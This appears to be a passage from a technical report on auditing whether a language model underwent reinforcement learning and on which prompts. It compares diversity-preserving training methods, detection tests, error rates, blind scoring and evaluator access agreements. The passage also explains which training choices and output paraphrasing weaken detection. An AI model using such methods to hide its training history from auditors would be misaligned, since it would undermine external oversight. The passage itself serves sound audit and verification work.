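Some of the fall in entropy doesn't involve any loss of correct alternatives. For a 0/1 reward and accuracy $\rho$, Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole responses into three parts:

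$$H(\pi) = h_b(\rho) + \rho H(\pi^+) + (1-\rho)H(\pi^-)$$

Here $h_b(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response is correct, $H(\pi^+)$ is the entropy among correct responses and $H(\pi^-)$ is the entropy among wrong ones. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If wrong responses have 30 nats of entropy and correct ones have 10, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers total entropy from 24.6 to 14.5 nats, even if the model keeps every correct solution in the same proportions. When an auditor sees low entropy, the cause may therefore be high accuracy.

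*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy fell more when the training data was less diverse. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000, but it had lower entropy. Two models that gained similar skill from RL can therefore differ in entropy, which an auditor might use to detect RL.

### Preserving token entropy

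The simplest remedy adds the model's average token entropy to the training objective:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \alpha H(\pi_\theta)$$

If $\alpha$ is too large, entropy rises rapidly, and if $\alpha$ is too small, the bonus has no effect. An adaptive version applies the bonus only while entropy is below a chosen threshold, and strengthens it for as long as entropy stays there. *Revisiting Entropy* tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the threshold set to the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than without the bonus. Average entropy would not have revealed that this model had been through RL.

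The bonus also weakens another possible sign of RL, overconfidence. Ordinary GRPO made the model more confident in both correct and wrong responses and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A positive entropy coefficient reduced this overconfidence, while a negative one increased it.

DAPO instead changes a limit on how fast probabilities can grow. Algorithms such as GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. For each token in a better-than-average response, they divide its current probability by its probability when the batch was sampled. Once this ratio passes the limit, usually 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit restrains only the less likely tokens.

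DAPO's "clip-higher" rule raises only the upper limit. With an upper limit of 1.28, a token's probability could grow from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 batches at the fastest rate allowed, compared with 22 at 1.2. In *Revisiting Entropy*, this change alone prevented the collapse and even raised entropy during training. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits but rise faster under clip-higher.

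Chen, Shi and colleagues vary the limits during training so that entropy follows a planned schedule. One schedule raises entropy and then lowers it. Another lets it oscillate between a floor at 20% of its initial value and a ceiling that falls over time. The finished model's entropy therefore depends partly on where in the schedule the developer stopped training.

An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over wrong answers as well as correct ones. Gai and colleagues measured its effect on tasks with different numbers of correct solutions, including Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

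| Task | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 from the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped on tasks with many correct solutions and hurt on tasks with few. *DyJR* (2026) reports a similarly weak result on reasoning benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 29.7 with token-entropy regularisation and 29.8 without it.

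### Staying close to the starting model

The usual KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the trained model's responses, so a solution that the model has stopped producing hardly affects it. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it penalises the trained model for losing any solution that the reference produces.

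Suppose the reference model gives each of two solutions a 50% probability, and RL reduces one of them to 1%. The usual penalty is then 0.64 nats, and the forward penalty is 1.61. If RL reduces that solution to one in a million, the usual penalty rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum in this example, while the forward penalty rises to 6.2 and has no upper limit. Researchers call penalties like the forward one "mass-covering".

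*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses this idea in a method called DPH-RL, which divides the training prompts into two sets. The model is free to explore on one set. On the other, the objective includes a penalty meant to retain existing abilities, based on either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence (which treats the two models symmetrically). In the comparison in *DyJR*, the Jensen–Shannon version had an average performance score of 31.3, against 29.8 for GRPO, but these scores don't measure how much variety the method preserved.

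*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) does measure variety. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using either a KL penalty or replay, in which training revisits correct solutions found earlier. The table gives its results on two tasks with a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the largest tested.

| Task and method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
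| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the starting model had a diversity score of 0.91, and the KL penalty kept it there without hurting performance. On MathIR, the penalty preserved more variety than replay did, but the model solved only a quarter as many problems. A KL penalty is therefore most useful when the starting model is already varied and doesn't have to change much to learn the task.

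Even then, a fixed penalty does not guarantee diversity. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with either the usual KL penalty or the Jensen–Shannon one, the optimum puts almost all probability on one strategy if its reward exceeds every other's by enough relative to the penalty's strength. Suppose a reference model uses two strategies equally often, one earning an average reward of 0.95 and the other 0.85. The optimum uses the better strategy 73% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time with a coefficient of 0.01. This is consistent with the earlier result that equally rewarded answers keep their proportions, because here the rewards differ.

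*DyJR* replays recent successful responses and uses a Jensen–Shannon penalty to keep the model close to them instead of to the pre-RL checkpoint. It averaged 34.1, compared with 31.7 when the reference stayed fixed. A moving reference limits how quickly variety disappears but not how far the model drifts overall, so a model trained this way could give varied answers and still differ greatly from its pre-RL checkpoint.

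### Preserving variety among correct answers

Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, treats correct and wrong responses differently. It starts with GRPO's usual advantage $A_i$, which compares a response's reward with the others in its group, and changes it as follows:

$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

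$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response. Log-probabilities are negative, so a rare correct response gets a larger bonus than a common one, and a rare wrong response gets a larger penalty.

The effect on correct answers is easiest to see at the optimum with a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the reference gave two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one 0.7, and ordinary RL changed these to 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. Suppose the smoothing bonus uses the reference's probabilities and is half as strong as the KL penalty. The new optimum comes from taking the square roots of the two correct probabilities, multiplying them by the reward factor of 9, and rescaling all three values to sum to 1. This gives 0.53, 0.38 and 0.09. Accuracy is higher than with ordinary RL, and most of the gain goes to the second correct answer. The ratio between the correct answers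 has also fallen from 2 to 1.4, so an auditor can no longer read the reference's ratio from the final model, as they could with an ordinary 0/1 reward.

Gai and colleagues compared pass@k for the base model, GRPO and their method. The table shows the change from the base model, in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
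| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 3,072 | −1.44 | +2.67 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

GRPO fell behind the base model between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. Differential smoothing never fell behind the base model, although it was slightly behind GRPO at 64 attempts. So even with the pre-RL checkpoint, an auditor can't treat pass@k curves that never cross as a sign of distillation.

An older approach adjusts rewards by the rank of each response's probability, so that unlikely correct solutions get a higher reward. Gai and colleagues found that differential smoothing outperformed this approach at every number of attempts in their experiments. They suggest that methods that change only the reward for correct solutions can lose accuracy because they make no compensating change to the reward for wrong ones.

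Conditional KL regularisation, from Huang and colleagues, combines the previous two ideas. It penalises changes in the distribution among correct answers and leaves overall accuracy free:

$$K(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta^+\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^+)$$

For each correct sample, the algorithm computes the log-ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, then subtracts the average log-ratio over all correct samples. If three correct samples have log-ratios of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the first gets a penalty of 0.3 and the third a bonus of 0.3, both multiplied by the regularisation strength. If all three had log-ratios of 0.6, there would be no penalty.

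Huang and colleagues tested the conditional penalty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the MATH problems. It gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty at settings that preserved similar variety among correct answers, including in runs of up to 20 passes over the data. If the penalty worked perfectly, the model would produce correct solutions more often but in the same proportions as before RL, so variety among correct answers could not be used to detect the training.

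RL can also be used to train a model towards a reward-weighted distribution. For a 0/1 reward, the natural target is the current model's own distribution among correct answers, $\pi_\theta^+$. Huang and colleagues show that minimising the KL divergence from that target to the model is the same as maximising $\log\rho$, the logarithm of the success rate, which is the objective of MaxRL. For any one prompt, the MaxRL gradient is the ordinary RL gradient divided by the success rate. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time therefore gets 20 times the weight it would get in ordinary RL, while one it solves half the time gets twice the weight. MaxRL protects variety mainly by giving more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. It does not by itself make the probabilities of different correct answers to the same problem more equal.

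### Equal entropy does not mean an unchanged model

A method can hold entropy constant while the model's behaviour changes considerably. Suppose a model initially gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and RL changes them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the second answer is correct, accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. Entropy stays at 1.03 nats, and the chance that two independent responses match stays at 38%, because the same three probabilities appear in a different order.

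The KL divergence from the old distribution does register the change:

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.194 \text{ nats}$$

An auditor who knows both distributions can divide each sampled answer's probability under the new one by its probability under the old one, then multiply these ratios over independent samples to get a likelihood ratio. If the samples come from the new model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by 0.194 per sample on average, so its expected value reaches $\ln 1{,}000$ after about 36 samples. With 36 samples, the range within one standard deviation of the mean logarithm corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 40 to about 30,000. Even a ratio of 40 is fairly strong evidence that the model differs from the reference.

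Entropy alone gives no evidence in this example, however precisely the auditor measures it, because it is the same for both distributions. The auditor can use the likelihood ratio to detect that the model has changed, but not to tell whether RL or SFT changed it.

### Detection results on DAPO, ProRL and regularised models

Clip-higher has not made DAPO models harder to audit. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues found that DIBA, which compares a model with its pre-RL checkpoint, had a higher AUC on both DAPO runs than on either GRPO run. They suggest this is because the DAPO models learned more, which changed their behaviour more on training prompts.

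A result on models that process images supports this explanation. DAPO left no stronger traces than GRPO in these models, and the training logs showed poor learning with DAPO. None of this evidence isolates the effect of clip-higher, because DAPO's other changes to GRPO, which include giving longer responses more influence and penalising excessive length, could also have affected the traces.

DAPO also doesn't reliably prevent diversity from falling. Zhang and colleagues measured a decline during training under both DAPO and GRPO. Neither run used a KL penalty, so their results don't show how DAPO compares with GRPO when GRPO has one. The decline seems to conflict with *Revisiting Entropy*, where clip-higher raised token entropy and higher entropy generally went with more varied responses. However, the two papers started from different models, and only Zhang and colleagues used the full DAPO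 recipe in this comparison. A model could also be less certain about individual tokens and still follow fewer lines of reasoning, but neither paper tests whether that happened.

Min-kNN Distance, a test that looks for near-identical responses to the same prompt, did about as well on DAPO-Qwen-32B (AUC 0.72) as on other RL models. On the Nemotron model, which had prolonged RL with a recipe called ProRL, its AUC was 0.80 for mathematics (95% confidence interval roughly 0.74 to 0.86) and 0.69 for code (roughly 0.62 to 0.76), with 100 prompts on each side. The mismatch between training and comparison prompts may have inflated all three AUCs. Zhang and colleagues measured the decline in diversity on their own training runs but not on the ProRL model, so the ProRL model's results can't show how well the test works when diversity survives.

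When Liu and colleagues strengthened regularisation by increasing the KL coefficient, DIBA still detected training prompts about as accurately in most cases. The main exception was the 3B model trained with GRPO, where the true positive rate fell at large coefficients. But at those coefficients the model's training reward had fallen almost to its level before RL, so there was little learning left to detect. The MathIR experiment showed the same trade-off, as the strongest penalty preserved variety but removed most of the performance. Liu and colleagues also found that altering a model's outputs after generation can weaken tests that rely on text alone.

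Neither team tested its detector on models trained with differential smoothing, conditional KL or replay. DIBA might still do well on them, because it relies heavily on improved success rates and these methods are meant to improve success. Min-kNN seems more vulnerable, because it relies on similarity between responses, which these methods try to prevent. But it may still work on a model that preserves several strategies. If 32 responses are spread evenly over six strategies, each strategy gets about five, and these could still be nearly identical. Min-kNN would fail only if responses within a strategy also stayed varied.

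### Telling such a model from one without RL

These detection results concern prompts, so they don't establish whether a model had RL at all. The best available evidence on that question comes from models trained with ordinary RL, and applying it to models whose RL was designed to keep outputs diverse requires caution.

**A differently pretrained model.** An auditor with only the final model has no sound way to distinguish RL that preserves diversity from different pretraining. Pretraining alone could have produced the same output distribution, and this kind of RL avoids the low diversity that might otherwise have suggested RL. Even ordinary RL can leave few traces outside its training domain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment comparing four base models with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions, which were trained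 by RL alone. On XSTest, a set of safety-related prompts, the average cosine similarity between the two versions' internal activations was at least 0.9998. For distilled models, it was between 0.79 and 0.96.

One of those four models appears to be the same SimpleRL-32B on which Min-kNN reached an AUC of 0.76 for mathematics problems. If so, a model can show signs of RL on its training prompts while its activations on other prompts are almost identical to the base model's. An auditor without the right prompts might therefore find little evidence of RL. However, the preliminary run was less fully recorded than the paper's main experiments, and the paper draws no general conclusion about RL from it.

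**An SFT model.** The final model alone is again insufficient, since SFT could in principle copy the varied outputs exactly. The starting model would help. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compared the features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT and after RL on identical data. SFT produced more features that were strongly specific to the trained model, and its new features stabilised early, whereas RL's developed gradually. Qwen models had shown the same pattern. But light SFT might also produce only a small change in features, and the paper's comparison does not show how a diversity-preserving objective would affect the difference between SFT and RL.

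The order of training stages can also mislead an auditor. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) extracted directions associated with different types of reasoning and used them to induce reasoning in the corresponding base models. This recovered about 76% of performance on average for four models trained by RL, but far less for models distilled by SFT. QwQ-32B, which had SFT followed by RL, resembled the distilled models. An auditor who used this difference as a test for RL would therefore miss the RL in QwQ-32B, even with the base model available.

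A distilled model can learn varied solutions from its teacher just as it can learn repetitive ones, so variety in its outputs doesn't show whether the student or the teacher had RL. Even with the starting model for comparison, pass@k curves may not separate the two cases, as the differential smoothing results showed.

Prompt-level traces don't resolve the ambiguity either. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and a teacher model scores them. *Leaky Students* (2026) found that records used in this process can be identified afterwards, even with text-only queries and without the responses generated during training. The objective, as Huang and colleagues write it, is also close to RL with an entropy bonus. For a teacher $\pi_t$,

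$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_t(y\mid x)] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term on the right rewards responses to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second rewards variety. A developer could reasonably call this either distillation or RL, so an auditor has to decide which label applies before asking whether the model had RL.

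## Choosing controls, setting error rates and wording the finding

Different training histories can produce the same outputs, so an auditor needs to know how often a test raises a false alarm. The auditor can measure this by running the test on models and prompts with known histories. Too few suitable models exist to establish a low false positive rate for model-level tests. A low rate is easier to establish for prompt-level tests, especially if a benchmark's owner sets aside control problems before releasing the benchmark.

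### A control panel for the model-level question

An auditor can train most of a control panel from one base model, using the same prompts throughout.

| Model in the panel | What its score reveals |
|---|---|
| The base model | Whether the test flags habits from pretraining |
| Ordinary RL, such as GRPO | Whether the test detects RL at all |
| Diversity-preserving RL | Whether the test depends on lost variety |
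| SFT on human-written answers | Whether any post-training triggers the test |
| SFT on the ordinary RL model's outputs | Whether imitating an RL-trained model triggers it |
| SFT on the diversity-preserving model's outputs | The same, when the teacher gives varied answers |
| Models with different pretraining and known histories | Whether the threshold works for other base models |

If a test flags an RL-trained model and its student equally often, a positive result can support only the finding that RL happened somewhere in the model's ancestry. The panel should also include rejection sampling, the form of SFT closest to RL, and SFT at RL's low learning rate, since small updates can look like a sign of RL. Each method needs several runs with different random seeds. Accuracy also affects entropy, so the auditor should save checkpoints during each run and compare models at similar accuracy.

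Several open families could supply part of the panel. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every stage, checkpoint and dataset in that family. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoint chains for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, and *Represented but misread* lists the chain for Apertus. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 released checkpoints from seven model lineages, including the last three in this table.

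| Family | Released checkpoints, in training order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Base, then SFT, DPO and RLVR for both Think and Instruct; RL-Zero directly from the base |
| OLMo 2 (1B to 32B) | Base, SFT, DPO, final RLVR model; the 1B version also has a checkpoint between two RLVR stages |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, final RLVR model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Base, SFT, GRPO |
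| InternLM2 7B | Base, SFT, online RL on human preferences |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Qwen3 base, SFT, RL on human preferences |

A checkpoint's labels need checking before it goes into the panel. *Coopshift* calls the last model in each lineage "Aligned", but in four of the seven lineages that model was trained with DPO and no online RL. In another lineage, SmolLM2, the SFT model's stated parent is not the lineage's base model.

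These families don't include the matched students. OLMo 3's Think SFT checkpoint was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, so it is a useful distillation control, but its teachers came from other families. The auditor would have to train students on the outputs of each RL model in the panel, as well as the diversity-preserving run.

The number of families also limits what an auditor can conclude from the panel. Models from the same base resemble one another, so each family counts as roughly one independent case. Even if a test raised no false alarms in any of the seven families, its false positive rate on new families could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated families with no false alarms. No published panel is close to that size, so an auditor can use these models to show that a test fails, but not that it is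 safe to use for accusations.

### Blind scoring and fixed thresholds

People who know which models had RL can easily, without meaning to, choose settings that separate them from the rest. A blind trial prevents this:

1. One person collects the models, gives each a code and keeps the key.
2. Another person develops the test on some families, then records the prompts, number of samples, temperature, length limit, score and threshold, and sends this record to a third party.
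3. That person scores the remaining families without the key and submits every result before anyone opens it.

Models sometimes state their own name or developer, so an automatic filter should remove this from responses that people will read. All descendants of one base model must stay on the same side of the development/test split. Otherwise the test could appear to detect RL when it is only detecting a base model it was developed on, such as OLMo 3.

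A test's settings can affect the result as much as the choice of test. Liu and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature altered DIBA's true positive rate, at a 0.1% false positive rate, by up to a factor of two. An auditor who tried several temperatures on the suspect model and reported the most striking result would not know the false positive rate of that procedure.

A threshold also has to suit the type of document being tested. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with some documents replaced, so they knew which documents each version was trained on. They compared documents using both versions. At a 1% false positive rate, a single threshold for all documents caught 3.8% of those used in training. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 16.5% overall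 and 52% for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The single threshold did worse because scientific papers not used in training had high scores, which raised the threshold for every type of document.

Banaei and colleagues specified one score before the experiment and labelled later ones exploratory. One of the later scores detected 8.8% with a single threshold, more than twice the share the original detected. An auditor could reasonably adopt it, but should first measure its error rate again on new data.

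### From a flag to a probability

The strength of a positive result is its likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

DIBA's best main run had a true positive rate of 15.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 154. This ratio is uncertain because the run had only 508 prompts. The actual false positive rate could have been about 0.6%, which would lower the ratio to about 26.

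Min-kNN Distance has an average AUC of 0.70 but no published true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Under the equal-variance normal model used earlier, an AUC of 0.70 means that the average scores for used and unused prompts are 0.74 standard deviations apart. The TPR would then be about 5.7% at 1% FPR, giving a likelihood ratio of about 6.

The table shows how probable it is, after a flag, that the developer used the prompt.

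| Probability before the test | Ratio of 154 | Ratio of 26 | Ratio of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 94% | 74% | 39% |
| 50% | 99% | 96% | 85% |

The 1% row fits a search through 10,000 prompts of which the developer used 100. The 50% row fits a case where there is already serious evidence, such as a former employee's statement. An auditor should state the prior and its source, because the prior can determine whether a flagged prompt was probably used or probably not.

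The true TPR may be lower than the normal assumption implies. Banaei and colleagues' original score had an AUC of 0.767, which by the same calculation implies a TPR of about 10% at 1% FPR, but they measured 3.8%. If Min-kNN fell short by the same proportion, its ratio of TPR to FPR would be little more than 2.

If a test doesn't flag a prompt, that is hardly any evidence that the developer left the prompt out of RL training. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR), which is 0.85 for DIBA's best run and 0.95 for Min-kNN. If the probability that the prompt was used starts at 50%, a negative result lowers it only to 46% with DIBA and 49% with Min-kNN.

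Multiplying the ratios from two tests is wrong unless their errors are independent. Easy prompts, for example, can cause false alarms in DIBA and might also produce responses so alike that Min-kNN would flag them.

### Pooling many prompts

A benchmark owner usually wants to know whether a developer used the benchmark, not whether they used one particular problem, so the owner can average scores over many problems to reduce random variation. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20.

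The result also shows how much a good reference model helps. Detecting training 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate took 13 matched pairs of documents when the reference model's training data differed only in the replaced documents, 14 when the reference was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before mid-training. Without a reference, the standard scores tested were close to guessing on single documents. All of these scores measure the probability of a fixed text, so the numbers may not apply to RL prompts.

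Pooling makes systematic errors worse. Suppose the suspect problems produce responses that are 0.2 standard deviations more rigid than the controls' for some unrelated reason, such as being easier. The table uses the same normal model as before, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Prompts pooled | TPR with well-matched controls | Actual FPR with the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
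| 1 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 84% | 7.6% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

With 400 prompts, the test would flag almost every innocent developer. Banaei and colleagues measured a mismatch much larger than this relative to the effect of training. Training on scientific papers raised the log-probability of similar papers outside the training data by 0.042 natural-log units per token. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023. The same could happen in RL if a developer trained on other competition problems and the auditor's controls came from textbooks. The mismatched problem sets in published tests therefore matter even more when testing a whole benchmark than when testing one prompt.

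Pooling also helps less when scores are correlated. If the scores on every pair of prompts have a correlation of 0.05, 100 prompts provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones.

The best protection is to choose the controls at random before the benchmark is released. Banaei and colleagues grouped documents by source and length, paired those of similar difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to train on. A benchmark owner could pair problems the same way and flip a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, keeping the other private. If no developer trained on the published problems, either problem in a pair is equally likely to score higher. The coin flips then determine the false positive rate, whichever score the auditor uses, and the auditor doesn't need the pre-RL checkpoint. A poor score will miss real training but won't increase the false positive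 rate.

Suppose the published problem has the more rigid responses in 120 of 200 such pairs. Chance alone would produce a count of 120 or more about 0.3% of the time. If the developer had used every published problem and the test had an AUC of 0.70, the expected count would be 140, and a count of exactly 120 would be 0.6 times as likely as under no training. If the developer had used half the problems, the expected count would be 120, and that count would be 56 times as likely as under no training. A small p-value therefore doesn't show that the developer used the whole benchmark.

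The coin flips remove differences in difficulty, but they can't show at which stage the model saw the problems. Banaei and colleagues put both versions of their model through SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR, and 89% of the average effect of mid-training exposure remained. An auditor who finds a difference after RL may therefore be seeing an effect of mid-training. Testing a hosted model also sends the private problems to its developer, so the owner may need new controls for the next audit.

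### What each level of access supports

| What the auditor holds | Strongest claim about prompts | Strongest claim about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text only | Responses are more alike on these prompts than on matched controls, which suggests exposure in some form of training | None about RL with a known error rate |
| Token probabilities | The same, with evidence from probabilities as well | It has probably had post-training |
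| Final weights | The same, with evidence from internal activations as well | It belongs to an identified family |
| Final weights plus the pre-RL checkpoint | Success or output probabilities changed more on these prompts than on matched controls | It changed in a way typical of training on its own outputs, through RL or rejection sampling |
| Training records that match the released weights | The developer used these prompts in this RL run | The developer ran this RL algorithm with this reward |

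A written finding should include the comparison, the error rate and the explanations that have not been ruled out. These examples are for a prompt-level audit that uses only sampled text.

| Result | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Positive | "In 120 of 200 pairs randomised before release, the model gave more similar responses to the published problem. Chance would produce a result this strong about 0.3% of the time. This is evidence that the model learned from some of the published problems, directly or through another model's outputs. It does not show that the developer used them in RL." |
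| Negative | "The test did not flag this problem. At the threshold we used, we estimate that it misses about 94% of problems used in training, so this result is not evidence that the developer left the problem out." |
| Inconclusive | "Responses to the suspect problems were unusually similar, but we had no controls of comparable difficulty. We cannot say whether training caused the similarity." |

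For the model-level question, an auditor with only the final model should write: "We cannot determine whether this model had RL." A positive prompt-level result doesn't change that, because the published tests assume that RL took place.

### What to request when the final model is not enough

The checkpoint saved immediately before RL is the most useful item, along with a list of every training stage between it and the released model. If other stages followed RL, the auditor also needs the checkpoint saved right after RL.

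A developer who won't hand over the weights could host the checkpoint and answer the auditor's queries. An interface that returns only text would let the auditor compare the two models' success rates, but Liu and colleagues think a change in success rate isn't enough evidence on its own when false alarms must be very rare. A better interface would also report the probabilities the checkpoint gives to the final model's responses. Liu and colleagues found that, at a low false positive rate, scoring the final model's responses worked better than scoring the checkpoint's own responses.

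The auditor should insist on unaltered outputs. When Liu and colleagues had another model paraphrase the responses in the 3B DAPO run, DIBA's true positive rate fell from 15.4% to 1.2%. The auditor also has to trust that the developer is serving the right checkpoint.

A cryptographic commitment reduces the need for that trust. Before RL begins, the developer computes a hash of the checkpoint file and gives the hash to a third party. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor later recomputes it from the file, or watches a trusted machine do so before it loads the model. A match shows that the developer had this exact file when they made the commitment. It doesn't show that RL started from that file, since a developer could commit to one checkpoint and train another.

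Training records can close this gap if the auditor can check them against the weights. For RL, the records would need to include the prompts, the sampled responses and their rewards, the settings, and regular checkpoints with the state of the optimiser. The auditor could then:

1. Run the reward function again on a sample of the responses.
2. Check that the checkpoint gives those responses the probabilities in the log.
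3. Repeat some randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results with the next checkpoint.
4. Check that the last checkpoint is the released model.

If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 20 would expose at least one false stretch 64% of the time, and repeating 60 would do so 95% of the time. Banaei and colleagues show that outsiders can rerun a whole mid-training stage, which uses fixed text, when the developer releases the optimiser state, data and data order. In RL the model generates text as it trains, so the auditor also needs the logged responses. Because numerical results differ slightly between machines, the comparison needs a tolerance, fixed in advance.

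Even accurate records of one run can't rule out RL at another time. To support the claim that a model had no RL, the records would have to connect every stage from the first checkpoint to the released model.

### What developers have promised outside evaluators

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes "training-run assessments" that could examine intermediate checkpoints, sampled responses, reward signals and SFT data. An RL auditor needs much the same records. Developers' public commitments in 2026 are usually less specific.

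In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a voluntary White House accord. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge alone does not entitle the evaluator to any particular checkpoint.

Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Such access might include pre-RL checkpoints, but does not necessarily do so.

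OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as offering "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms for two of the organisations. Apollo Research gets access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. METR can sample from "relevant checkpoints" of OpenAI's largest RL run and examine responses generated during training.

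METR's terms are the closest to what this kind of audit requires, but they don't specify whether the checkpoint the run started from is "relevant". OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme gives much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

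The word "checkpoint" can be misleading. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 "early model checkpoints". An early checkpoint could come from before RL, from the middle of it, or from shortly before release. An auditor requesting a checkpoint should therefore specify which stage of training it should come from.

The agreements with OpenAI cover misaligned behaviour and safeguards, not whether a model was trained with RL or whose prompts the developer used. They apply only to the organisations that OpenAI selected, so a benchmark owner with a complaint would have to negotiate access separately.
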